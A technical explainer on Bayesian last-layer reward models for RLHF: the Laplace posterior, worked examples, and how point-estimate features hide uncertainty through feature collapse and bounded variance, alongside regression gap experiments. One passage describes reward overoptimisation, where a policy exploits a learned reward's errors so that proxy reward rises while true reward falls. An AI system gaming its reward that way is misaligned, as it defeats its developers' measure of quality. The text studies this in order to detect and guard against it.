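# What a Bayesian last layer cannot express about reward when its features are point estimates

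## How a Bayesian last layer represents uncertainty about reward

A reward model assigns a number to an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer, to estimate how good people would judge it to be. Developers fit the model to human judgements and then train the system to produce outputs that score well, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An ordinary reward model returns only this number, with no indication of how reliable it is. A Bayesian last layer, or neural-linear model, adds that indication with little extra computation. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the network's final layer and a single fitted value for each weight in the earlier layers. How much of the uncertainty about reward it captures depends on those earlier layers, whose weights are fixed.

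A reward model of this kind has the form

r(x) = wᵀφ(x)

where x is the input (a prompt together with a response, or a state in a game) and φ is the feature map, meaning the whole network below its last layer. The feature map turns x into a vector of d numbers, the features, and w holds one weight for each.

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a score on either, so the data usually come as pairwise comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects comparisons to rewards. The probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

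s = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = σ(wᵀΔφ), with Δφ = φ(a) − φ(b)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. A lead of 0 in reward gives a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The likelihood of a whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over the choices people actually made. Bradley and Terry gave each item its own free score. Reward models compute the score from features, which lets them rate answers nobody has compared, and this regression form goes back to Springall in 1973, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). With the features held fixed it is simply logistic regression on feature differences, as Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out. Since only differences enter, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.

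### Why anyone wants the uncertainty

Two people may disagree about the same pair of answers, and more data will not change that. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and the probability s already expresses it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having limited data, and more data can remove it. Wang, Kawasaki and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multivariate Bayesian Last Layer for Regression with Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition* that, for Bayesian last layers in regression, epistemic uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of observations N grows. When s is 50%, annotators may really be split or the model may have seen nothing like this pair before, and s alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

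The distinction matters when someone has to decide which comparisons to pay for. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain. In a test on film reviews with the small language model GPT-2, a reward model trained on 5% of the available comparisons, chosen this way, was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, pick a promising answer, then pair it with one that is either strong itself or makes the outcome of the comparison hard to predict.

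The other use is caution. A policy (the system under training) that pushes hard on a learned reward tends to find inputs where the reward model is wrong, and the learned reward climbs while the true reward stalls or falls. Practitioners call this reward overoptimisation. An obvious remedy is to subtract something where the reward is poorly known, and Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out how much. They imagine an adversary who may swap the believed distribution of reward for a worse one, at a price of β times the divergence between the two. If the belief is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, the adversary's best move leaves an effective reward of exactly

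μ − v/(2β)

For simplicity, the paper sets β equal to the coefficient that keeps the policy near its starting point in RLHF. At β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.2 points of reward for a standard deviation of 0.2 and 5 points for a standard deviation of 1. According to the paper, the penalty helps only if v tracks the true epistemic uncertainty.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, show that a lower bound on predicted return can expose a bad policy that the mean favors. They learned rewards for Atari games from ranked demonstrations, with a distribution over the last layer only, and then scored several policies. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a mean predicted return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best trained policy, because the learned reward function gave a small reward for every step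 survived. The idle policy's true score was zero. Its lower bound, the 5th percentile of predicted return, was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best trained policy. The lower bound was less reliable in Breakout, where it was slightly higher for the idle policy (1.0) than for the weakest trained policy (0.5), and lowest (−370) for the policy with by far the best true score. Adding one ranked demonstration from the idle policy and one from the best-scoring policy corrected both errors.

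### Deriving the last-layer posterior

Start with a belief about w before any data: each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The number λ is the prior precision, and a larger λ means a firmer belief that the weights are small. Now take n comparisons, write Δφᵢ for the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other, and let sᵢ = σ(wᵀΔφᵢ). By Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Its negative logarithm, up to a constant, is

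L(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² − Σ log σ(wᵀΔφᵢ)

Minimising L gives the best-fitting weights ŵ. This is ordinary training of the last layer with a penalty on large weights. L is convex, so it has only one minimum.

The exact posterior has no convenient formula, since the logistic function does not combine neatly with a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on ŵ whose spread comes from the curvature of the loss there. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, set out the steps for neural networks in general. Expand L to second order around ŵ. The first-order term vanishes because ŵ is a minimum, which leaves

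L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). Exponentiating −L turns this into a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹.

It remains to find H. The gradient of −log σ(wᵀΔφᵢ) is −(1 − sᵢ)Δφᵢ. The derivative of the logistic function is s(1 − s), so differentiating once more gives sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)ΔφᵢΔφᵢᵀ. The prior contributes λ on the diagonal. Hence

H = λI + Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ΔφᵢΔφᵢᵀ

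with every sᵢ taken at ŵ. Each comparison adds precision along its own Δφ and nowhere else. It adds most when s is near ½, where s(1 − s) reaches its maximum of ¼, and almost nothing when the outcome was a foregone conclusion. Shen and colleagues compare the latter case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which says little about the strength of either.

Reward is linear in w, so its distribution follows directly:

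variance of one reward: φ(x)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x)

variance of a difference in reward: ΔφᵀH⁻¹Δφ

The second quantity is sounder. Adding the same fixed vector to the features of every input leaves every Δφ unchanged, so H and all the predicted preferences also stay the same, but φᵀH⁻¹φ changes. The variance of a single reward therefore depends on the arbitrary origin of the feature space, and so does any penalty based on that variance.

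All of this applies only to the last layer. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) gives the full approximation as the product of a Gaussian over the last layer's weights and a point mass on every earlier weight. Using a point mass means assuming that the features are known exactly.

### A case with two features

Suppose φ has two coordinates, formality and length, and λ = 1. Annotators judge sixteen pairs of answers and prefer the more formal answer in eight of them. The answers in each pair have the same length and differ by one unit of formality, so Δφ = (1, 0). The best fit is then ŵ = (0, 0) and every s is ½, so each comparison adds ¼ to the top-left entry of H, which becomes 1 + 16 × ¼ = 5. The entry for length keeps its prior value of 1, and the off-diagonal entries are zero. Inverting H gives a variance of 0.2 for the weight on formality and 1 for the weight on length.

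If instead all sixteen annotators prefer the formal answer, the weight on formality solves w₁ = 16(1 − s), which gives w₁ ≈ 1.97 and s ≈ 0.88. Then s(1 − s) is about 0.108, the top-left entry is about 2.72, and the variance is 0.37. The weight is less well determined when annotators are unanimous than when they are divided, because once s is close to 1, a larger weight would predict nearly the same votes.

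| Quantity | Features | Variance, votes 8–8 | Variance, votes 16–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of a long, formal answer | φ = (1, 1) | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Reward of a long, informal answer | φ = (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference between those two | Δφ = (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Difference for an unfamiliar pair | Δφ = (−½, √3/2) | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The two long answers have poorly known rewards, but the doubt about length is common to both and cancels in the difference.

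The unfamiliar pair comes from a proof by Das and colleagues, in which every prompt but one gives the feature difference (1, 0) and the exception gives (−½, √3/2). A learner that draws prompts at random will probably miss the exception, put no weight on the second feature, and rank the exceptional pair the wrong way round. With the sixteen unanimous votes above, the predicted reward difference for that pair is −0.98, which has the wrong sign, but its variance is 0.84, more than twice that of the familiar pairs. A last-layer posterior is good at representing this kind of uncertainty, which can arise along any direction that the features contain and the data have not covered.

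Many implementations drop the factor s(1 − s) because it depends on ŵ, so keeping it means recomputing the whole sum at each refit. Das and colleagues leave it out of the practical version of their method, and the comparison of uncertainty methods in *RewardUQ* (2026) follows them. Since the factor never exceeds ¼, omitting it overstates the information in each comparison by at least four times. In the evenly split case, the variance along formality would be 1/17, or about 0.06, instead of 0.20. *RewardUQ* includes a tunable multiplier on the standard deviation, which can correct the overall scale but cannot restore the lower weight of lopsided comparisons.

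### Where the features come from

The formulas are the same regardless of how φ is produced. Methods differ in how much the comparisons shape the feature map and in whether the map stays fixed.

Some researchers take φ from a frozen pretrained network. Das and colleagues use a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, and Cercola and colleagues attach a head of about 512 parameters to a frozen language model. The comparisons then don't affect the features, which reflect only the distinctions learned in pretraining.

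Others train the network on comparisons first and then freeze it. Brown and colleagues did this with a 64-dimensional feature map. They worried that a network fitted to a few preferences would miss features that matter to the true reward, so they added training tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting the next state of the game or reconstructing the screen. The combination did better than either kind of training alone. One version of the method in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) fits the features and the last-layer distribution together, but it still produces a single setting of the features.

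A third group retrains the feature map as comparisons arrive. Shen and colleagues use the last-layer formulas to choose batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons, and retrain their entire reward model (a small network on top of fixed language-model embeddings) after each batch. In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) study bandit problems, where a system repeatedly picks an action and observes its reward. They update the Bayesian regression after every observation but the network only occasionally. After each network update, they pass all past data through the new network so that the regression matches the new features. They warn that this step may take too much computation in practice.

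### Cost and origins

The main argument for stopping at the last layer is that it saves memory and computation. The Hessian for n weights has n² entries. For the 512-parameter head of Cercola and colleagues, that is about 262,000 numbers, which any laptop can store and invert. The language model beneath it has 70 million parameters, which is small by current standards, yet its full Hessian would have about 5 quadrillion entries. Prediction takes one pass through the network and a matrix-vector product, which requires on the order of d² operations. Methods that sample from the posterior benefit just as much, because each demonstration has to go through the network only once if only w varies. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples this way in about five minutes on a laptop. If every weight could vary, each new sample would need its own passes over all the demonstrations.

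Comparing the last layer with a full Hessian makes the last layer look somewhat better than it should. Daxberger and colleagues note that a suitable approximation to the Hessian, such as keeping only its diagonal, usually makes it possible to treat all the weights as uncertain. The choice is therefore often between an exact Hessian for a small part of the network and a rough one for all of it.

The Laplace approximation dates from the eighteenth century, and MacKay brought it to neural networks in the early 1990s. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2008) and Lázaro-Gredilla and Figueiras-Vidal (2010) confined Bayesian inference to the last layer. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (Snoek, Rippel and colleagues, 2015) used this approach to search for good training settings, with computation that grows only linearly with the number of trials. Riquelme and colleagues named the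 approach Neural Linear.

The variance formulas depend on an input x only through φ(x), which allows three failures. The first is feature collapse, in which φ maps inputs that differ in a relevant way to nearly the same vector, so they receive nearly the same reward and confidence. The second is an ignored direction, along which inputs can move away from the training data without changing φ(x), so the variance stays as low as it was near the data. The third is a stale posterior, in which ŵ and H still describe the old features after retraining.

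## What the mathematics says a last-layer posterior cannot express

Feature collapse and ignored directions follow from the algebra of the last layer, whatever the data. A whole-network posterior is a distribution over all the weights, including those that produce the features. Comparing it with a last-layer posterior is the easiest way to see what is lost by fixing the feature map.

### Two sources of variance

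Let θ stand for the weights below the last layer and φ_θ for the feature map they produce. Under a whole-network posterior both θ and w are uncertain. The law of total variance, an identity that holds for any pair of random quantities with finite variance, splits the variance of a reward in two:

Var[r(x)] = E_θ[ Var(r(x) | θ) ] + Var_θ( E[r(x) | θ] )

Every term here is conditional on the comparisons collected so far. The first term is uncertainty given the features. For a fixed θ, the formulas of the previous section apply, so this term is roughly the average of φ_θ(x)ᵀH_θ⁻¹φ_θ(x) over the plausible settings of θ. The second term is uncertainty about the features. Each θ has a best-fitting last layer ŵ_θ and therefore a predicted reward ŵ_θᵀφ_θ(x), and this term measures how much that prediction varies across the plausible settings of θ. The same split applies to a difference in reward,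 with φ_θ(a) − φ_θ(b) in place of φ_θ(x).

A last-layer posterior fixes the features at a single setting, θ̂. It therefore evaluates the first term at θ̂ instead of averaging it, and drops the second, because a prediction cannot vary across feature settings when there is only one. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this omission among the method's inherent limitations. The identity does not show how much the omission matters. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, argue that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features and not from the features themselves, which would make the second term small.

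Researchers more often use the law to separate noise from ignorance. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020), for instance, splits the variance of an outcome into expected data noise and what it calls knowledge uncertainty. The split above further divides the knowledge uncertainty.

A last-layer posterior can overstate the variance, even though it leaves out a term that cannot be negative, because the term it keeps can be too large. Suppose two feature maps are equally plausible and predict the same reward difference for some pair of answers. Under the first map, the pair lies along a direction that no training pair covered, and the variance is 1. Under the second, the pair resembles many training pairs, and the variance is 0.1. The whole-network variance is the average, 0.55, but a developer whose training run ended at the first map would report 1.

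The conclusion does hold in one important case, when all the weights are jointly Gaussian and the reward is linear in them. The variance given θ is then the same for every θ, so the first term at θ̂ equals its average and the only error is the missing second term. The linearised whole-network posterior, which treats the network as linear in all its weights around their trained values, has this form. Compared with this posterior, under the same prior and noise level, a last layer understates or matches the variance at every input. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (Raha, Khare and Patra, 2026) proves a version of this for any subset of the weights. Averaged over inputs like those in training, the variance from the subset never exceeds the variance from the full set, and it never falls as the subset grows. Both sides of this inequality are approximations, so the theorem does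 not extend to the exact posterior of a nonlinear network. It also assumes a common prior, whereas practitioners often tune the prior variance separately for each method, and a large prior variance on the last layer can more than make up the shortfall at some inputs.

### Inputs that share a feature vector

No tuning of the prior can help when the feature map gives two inputs the same vector. Suppose φ(x) = φ(x′). Then for every possible w,

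r(x) − r(x′) = wᵀ(φ(x) − φ(x′)) = wᵀ0 = 0

The difference is zero for every w, so it is zero with probability 1 under any distribution over w. These distributions include the prior, the exact posterior, its Laplace approximation and an ensemble of last layers trained on shared features. The argument does not depend on the data. Each of the two rewards may still have a large variance, but they are equal for every w.

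Asking people to compare x and x′ does not help either. Because Δφ = 0 for this pair, the likelihood is σ(0) = ½ whatever the weights are, and the comparison adds nothing to the gradient or to H. If a thousand annotators all preferred x, the last-layer posterior would not change. The model would still predict a 50% preference with no epistemic uncertainty, as it would for a pair with ample evidence that people are evenly split. A method that collects labels for the pairs with the most uncertain difference in reward, as Das and colleagues do, would rank this pair last.

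Exact equality is an extreme case, but near-equality is almost as bad. Let the two vectors lie a distance ε apart. Before any data, the standard deviation of the reward difference is ε/√λ. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a true difference of 1 therefore lies 100 standard deviations out. Data can overcome this in principle, by making the weight along that direction very large, but the prior resists. Suppose nothing else in the dataset bears on the direction. If n annotators unanimously prefer x, the fitted lead z satisfies

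z = nε²(1 − σ(z))/λ

If the features of two answers are a distance of 1 apart, about four unanimous votes give the preferred answer a reward lead of 1, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%. At a distance of 0.01, the same lead takes about 37,000 votes. The number of votes needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the distance, so if a feature map shrinks the distance by a factor of 100, the last layer needs 10,000 times as many votes to learn the distinction.

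Ordinary training does not penalize feature collapse. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), networks trained to discriminate can learn to discard much of their input, since relying on a shortcut may raise accuracy on the training data. Unfamiliar inputs can then have the same features as familiar ones, and no test based on those features can detect them. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows the effect in a small trained classifier, which stays confident far from its data.

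A distribution over θ can represent the missing uncertainty. Two inputs with the same features under θ̂ will usually have different features under a slightly different θ, and if the last layer puts weight on the features that differ, their predicted rewards will differ too. The second term of the decomposition is then positive for the difference between their rewards. This does not help with information that never reaches the network. If the software cuts off a long answer before passing it to the model, answers that differ only after the cut have the same features under every θ.

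Some corrections to the last layer raise its variance without solving this problem. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) starts from the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights. This gradient consists of φ(x), for the last layer, and a much longer vector for the earlier layers, which a standard last-layer posterior ignores. The paper approximates the longer vector by Aφ(x), where A is a matrix fitted by least squares on the training inputs. This replaces a prior covariance of I on the last layer with I + AᵀA. Since AᵀA has no negative eigenvalues, the new variance is never below the old one (Theorem 3.3). But the corrected formula still depends on x only through φ(x), so if two inputs share a feature vector, the variance of the difference between their outputs remains zero.

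### A ceiling on the variance

Recall that H = λI + Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)ΔφᵢΔφᵢᵀ. The sum has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of H is at least λ and every eigenvalue of H⁻¹ is at most 1/λ. Therefore

φ(x)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x) ≤ ‖φ(x)‖²/λ

The right-hand side is the variance before any data arrive, and data can only lower it. For a difference in reward, the variance is at most ‖Δφ‖²/λ. An unusual input therefore increases the last layer's variance only if it lengthens the feature vector or turns it towards a direction that the comparisons have covered thinly.

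In many transformers, the networks behind current language models, only the second of these is possible. Just before the output layer, these networks rescale the final vector so that its d coordinates have a mean square of 1, then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. If no constant exceeds g in size, then ‖φ(x)‖² ≤ g²d for every possible text. (Some versions also add a fixed vector, which changes the bound but leaves it finite.) The variance of a single reward is therefore at most g²d/λ. Two such vectors are at most 2g√d apart, so the variance of the difference between two rewards is at most 4g²d/λ.

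The limit tightens as comparisons accumulate. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of H. The same argument gives a ceiling of 4g²d/m for the variance of a difference in reward, and m rises above λ once the comparisons cover every direction in feature space. If d = 512, g = 1 and m = 5,000, the variance is at most 0.41, a standard deviation of 0.64, whether the pair consists of ordinary answers, random strings or text in a language absent from the training data. The pessimistic penalty v/(2β) described earlier is therefore also bounded, even when a policy produces unfamiliar text, and its maximum shrinks as developers collect more comparisons of familiar text.

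Normalisation also bounds the learned reward, by ‖ŵ‖g√d, so a policy cannot drive it to infinity. A low variance is correct if reward is a linear function of these features for all text, including strange text. Whether it is depends on the features, and the last layer drops the term that includes uncertainty about this.

The height of the ceiling depends partly on an arbitrary choice of feature scale. Multiplying all the features by 10 and dividing the weights by 10 leaves every predicted reward unchanged, but it raises the ceiling a hundredfold if λ stays the same. Training that penalises w and leaves the features free can inflate the features, because larger features permit smaller last-layer weights at no loss of fit. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument for training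 on the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data after averaging over w, but the argument fails there. With a fixed prior on w, larger features spread the model's predictions over an ever wider range, and the probability of the observed values eventually falls towards zero. Under either kind of training, a developer can conclude little from a standard deviation of 0.64 without knowing how λ relates to the scale of the features.

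### Correctness and length

A small example shows how much can depend on the feature map. Suppose answers vary only in correctness c and length l. Annotators judge 100 training pairs, and in every pair one answer is one unit more correct and one unit longer than the other, a difference of (1, 1). How uncertain should a model be about a new pair that differs by (1, −1), where one answer is more correct and the other is longer?

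If every weight has a prior variance of 1 (λ = 1) and the factor s(1 − s) is at its maximum of ¼ for every comparison, the 100 comparisons add 25ΔφΔφᵀ to the precision matrix.

Start with a linear model on both attributes. The comparisons add 25 to every entry of a two-by-two matrix, so

H = [ 26 25 ; 25 26 ]

The posterior precision matrix has eigenvalues 51 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The data provide a good deal of information about the sum of the two weights and none about their difference. The new pair has squared length 2 and lies entirely along the second direction, so its variance is 2/1 = 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41. Both are correctly unchanged from the prior.

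Now suppose the feature map keeps only correctness, φ = c. Every training pair has Δφ = 1, so H = 1 + 25 = 26. The new pair also has Δφ = 1, so it is indistinguishable from a training pair by this feature. Its variance is 1/26 and its standard deviation is 0.20, about a seventh of what it was. Widening the prior does not help, because even with infinite prior variance the standard deviation would be √(1/25), which is also 0.20.

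Finally, let the feature map be φ = (c + l)/√2. Training pairs have Δφ = √2, so H = 1 + 25 × 2 = 51. The new pair has Δφ = (1 − 1)/√2 = 0, so by the collapse argument its variance is zero for any H.

We need predictions to see which of these figures is harmful. Suppose all 100 annotators chose the answer that was both more correct and longer, and use the fitted value of s(1 − s) instead of ¼. The table adds a feature map that keeps only length. A positive difference favours the more correct, shorter answer.

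| Feature map | Standard deviation, factor held at ¼ | Predicted difference, unanimous votes | Standard deviation, unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and l | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| c alone | 0.20 | +3.36 | 0.49 |
| l alone | 0.20 | −3.36 | 0.49 |
| (c + l)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map that keeps only c and the map that keeps only l fit the training data equally well, since every training pair has Δφ = 1 under both. But the map that keeps c implies a 97% chance that people will prefer the correct answer, while the map that keeps l implies a 3% chance. Under either model, the two predictions are about 14 standard deviations apart. A developer with only one of these models would see a confident prediction and no sign that another model fits the data equally well and predicts the opposite.

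The law of total variance gives the size of the missing variance. If the two maps are equally plausible and all others are ignored, the first term is the average of two equal variances, 0.49² ≈ 0.24. The second term, which the last layer drops, is the variance of a prediction that is +3.36 or −3.36 with equal probability, 3.36² ≈ 11.3. The total standard deviation is about 3.4, and the dropped term accounts for 98% of the variance. Real posteriors range over many more maps, so the percentage is only an illustration, but it shows that the dropped term need not be small.

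The disagreement between the two feature maps does not have to shrink as data arrive. With 10,000 unanimous pairs of the same kind instead of 100, the standard deviation under either map falls from 0.49 to 0.35, while the two predictions move apart, from ±3.36 to ±7.23. A few pairs in which correctness and length point in opposite directions would resolve the disagreement, but neither model's variance shows that these pairs are worth collecting.

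The map that ignores length also shows what happens as inputs move away from the data. If the longer answer in the new pair is longer by ten units instead of one, the difference is (1, −10). With the factor at ¼ again, the linear model on both attributes gives a standard deviation of 7.8, up from 1.41. The map with c alone still gives 0.20, and would do so even if the lengths differed by a million units. Length has no effect on the learned reward either, so optimizing that reward gives a policy no push to change length, but also does nothing to hold it fixed. If something else in training makes answers longer, neither the learned reward nor its variance will respond.

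Thakur and colleagues explain why training does not discourage such maps. The likelihood depends on the features only at the training inputs, so variation elsewhere does not improve it, and a penalty on the size of the network's weights suppresses that variation. In the example, ordinary training even favours the map that merges the new pair. With unanimous votes, the minimum of the penalised loss L is about 9.1 for c alone or l alone and about 5.8 for (c + l)/√2, because the combined feature separates the training pairs more widely and so needs a smaller weight. The full two-attribute model also reaches 5.8, so keeping the second feature does not improve the fit, and a network whose weights are penalised would lose it.

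### Far from the data

The best-known theorem in favour of Bayesian last layers concerns inputs very far from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) studies two-class classifiers, whose output passes through the same logistic function as a Bradley-Terry comparison. The networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Hein and co-workers had already proved that when an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, is multiplied by a growing number δ, the confidence of an ordinary ReLU classifier tends to 100% for almost every x, even when δx no longer resembles a meaningful input.

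The reason is that a ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces. Once δ is large enough, δx stays within one piece, where the features have the form

φ(δx) = δUx + b

for a fixed matrix U and vector b. The features grow in proportion to δ, the output ŵᵀφ(δx) grows with them, and the logistic function turns a large output into near-certainty.

A Gaussian over the last layer changes this. Let Σ be its covariance, which is H⁻¹ for the Laplace approximation. Averaging the logistic function over w gives a probability of roughly σ(z), where

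z(x) = ŵᵀφ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x))

As δ grows, the numerator grows in proportion to δ. The variance under the square root grows as δ², so the denominator also grows in proportion to δ. The ratio settles at a constant, and confidence has a limit below 100%:

limiting confidence ≤ σ( ‖ŵ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min(Σ)) )

where λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar limit for a Gaussian over all the weights, and their point is that the last layer alone is enough to get one.

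The guarantee holds, but it is weak. If ‖ŵ‖ = 1 and the smallest eigenvalue is 1, confidence cannot exceed 83%. If the eigenvalue is 0.01, the limit is 99.99999%. In the example above, the limit is 99.998% for the map with c alone and unanimous votes. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, acknowledge that such networks can remain overconfident far from the data, where confidence should ideally be 50%. Confidence would fall to 50% only if the variance grew faster than δ², which a finite number of ReLU features cannot achieve.

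Since φᵀΣφ is at least λ_min(Σ)‖φ‖², the same bound on confidence holds for every feature vector, including those of the training inputs. The inequality therefore does not imply that confidence falls as inputs become less familiar. For a feature map without constant terms, the proof shows that confidence never falls along a fixed direction once δx has entered its last linear piece. As δ increases, confidence rises towards its limit or stays level.

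Their experiments show both the strength and the weakness. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the ordinary network had an average confidence of 98.9% on random noise scaled up by 100. A last-layer Laplace approximation reduced this to 50.6%. They chose the prior variance partly to make confidence low on noise images, which favours the method on this test. Even so, on the ten-class version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with noise scaled up by 2,000, the last-layer approximation left confidence at 99.9%, while an approximation over all the layers reduced it to 55.6%. They suggest that the last-layer covariance may have been too small in that case. The theorem does not cover ten classes, but a small covariance also makes its two-class limit useless.

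The argument that variance grows with δ² does not apply to merged inputs or ignored directions, because z depends on x only through φ(x). If φ(x) = φ(x′), the two inputs receive the same confidence, however far apart they are. If the features ignore the direction x, then Ux = 0 and φ(δx) stays at b, so neither the variance nor the confidence changes with δ. The argument needs feature vectors that lengthen as δ grows, which a transformer that normalises its final vector rules out. It is also unclear what multiplying a written answer by 100 would mean.

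The infinite-feature extension partly overcomes these limits by adding a second source of variance that depends on the input itself. It behaves like a layer of infinitely many ReLU features spread over the input space. Its variance grows as δ³, which is fast enough to reduce confidence far from the data to an even split between the classes. The added variance is designed to be negligible near the training data so that it does not disturb predictions there. Two answers that resemble the training data and share a feature vector would therefore still receive the same reward, with almost no uncertainty about the difference.

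## Regression experiments on uncertainty where training data are missing

An input can be unfamiliar even when it lies between two regions that the training data cover well. For example, a reward model might be trained on many comparisons of very short answers and many of very long ones, but few of medium length. To test such cases, researchers delete a region from a training set, train a network on the rest, and check whether its predictions are less certain in the gap than where data remain.

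Most of these tests use regression, where the model predicts a number. If the targets have Gaussian noise of variance σ², the last-layer posterior is exactly Gaussian, with H = λI + Σφᵢφᵢᵀ/σ². The Laplace approximation is then unnecessary, so it cannot cause a failure.

The simplest experiment has one input variable. In *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, Ober and Rasmussen (2019) drew 100 training inputs from the ranges −4 to −2 and 2 to 4, with targets equal to x³ plus noise. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then put a Bayesian last layer on its features. In the gap between the two ranges, the resulting uncertainty looked worse than that of the same network with a constant noise level and no Bayesian layer, though it looked better at the outer edges.

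### Scores on tables with a region removed

Ober and Rasmussen then used real measurements from the UCI repository, a standard collection of small datasets. Foong and co-workers had made "gap" versions of these datasets by leaving a range of the inputs out of training and using it for testing.

The score is the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a model gives to each held-out value. Higher is better. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and standard deviation s, the score on a value y is

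−ln s − (y − μ)²/(2s²) − 0.92

The penalty for an error of 1 is half a point when s = 1 and 50 points when s = 0.1, so confident errors are penalized heavily.

Ober and Rasmussen compared three variants. The first keeps the features of an ordinarily trained network. The second chooses the features to maximise the marginal likelihood, with a penalty on large weights. The third also uses the marginal likelihood but puts a prior on the noise variance. They set this prior in two ways, by marginal likelihood and by performance on validation data. The table gives their results for networks with two hidden layers on the naval dataset, which concerns a ship's propulsion plant.

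| Model | Score, ordinary test split | Score, gap split | Typical error in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no Bayesian layer | 5.70 | −61 | 0.03 |
| Bayesian last layer, ordinary features | 6.65 | −42 | 0.03 |
| Penalised marginal likelihood | 8.58 | −12,295 | 0.01 |
| Uncertain noise, prior set by marginal likelihood | 8.61 | −5.8 | 0.01 |
| Uncertain noise, prior set on validation data | 7.96 | −2.3 | 0.01 |

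Penalised marginal likelihood gave nearly the best score on the ordinary split and by far the worst in the gap. Its predictions in the gap were more accurate than the ordinary network's, but it was too confident in them. A score of −12,295 means that errors were typically about 157 times the standard deviation the model reported. That score varies widely between splits (its standard error is 7,478), but the same variant also scored −96 on the energy dataset, where the other two-layer models scored between −3.9 and −6.6.

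A prior on the noise variance prevented the worst failures. Ober and Rasmussen explain that maximising the marginal likelihood over so many feature weights tends to push the estimated noise towards zero, and the prior counteracts this. But a larger noise estimate widens the predictions everywhere, so a better gap score does not prove that the model became less certain specifically in the gap.

The results also depended on careful tuning. For most of the models, 50 rounds of automated search were used to choose settings such as penalties and learning rates. When Ober and Rasmussen instead used values that a practitioner might choose by intuition, every two-layer model did significantly worse on at least one ordinary dataset. Two-layer models generally overfitted more than one-layer models, and Ober and Rasmussen expected deeper networks to be worse still.

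### Features that do not vary in the gap

Ober and Rasmussen concluded that a Bayesian last layer can represent uncertainty in gaps in the training data reasonably well. Thakur and colleagues object that the log-likelihood cannot establish this, because a model whose predictions there happen to be correct scores best when its uncertainty is low, whether or not there was any basis for those predictions.

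Two models of the cubic function illustrate the point, one trained with a strong penalty on its weights and one with none. The penalised model was nearly as certain in the gap between the training data as on the data itself, while the other was properly uncertain there. The penalised model's test score was slightly better, so a developer who chose the penalty by validation score could select the overconfident model.

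To find the cause, Thakur and colleagues drew random last-layer weights from the prior and plotted the resulting functions. With the penalty, these functions barely varied in the gap. The posterior can only reweight functions that the prior contains, so its functions could not vary there either. Without the penalty, small networks consistently produced features that did not vary in the gap, and larger ones produced varied features only in some runs, depending on their random starting weights.

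Their remedy, called LUNA, trains several temporary last layers, or heads, on one shared feature map. Each head fₘ(x) = wₘᵀφ(x) has to fit the data, and an extra term pushes the heads apart. Training maximises

average log-likelihood of the heads − γ‖all weights‖² − κ Σ cos²(∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ)

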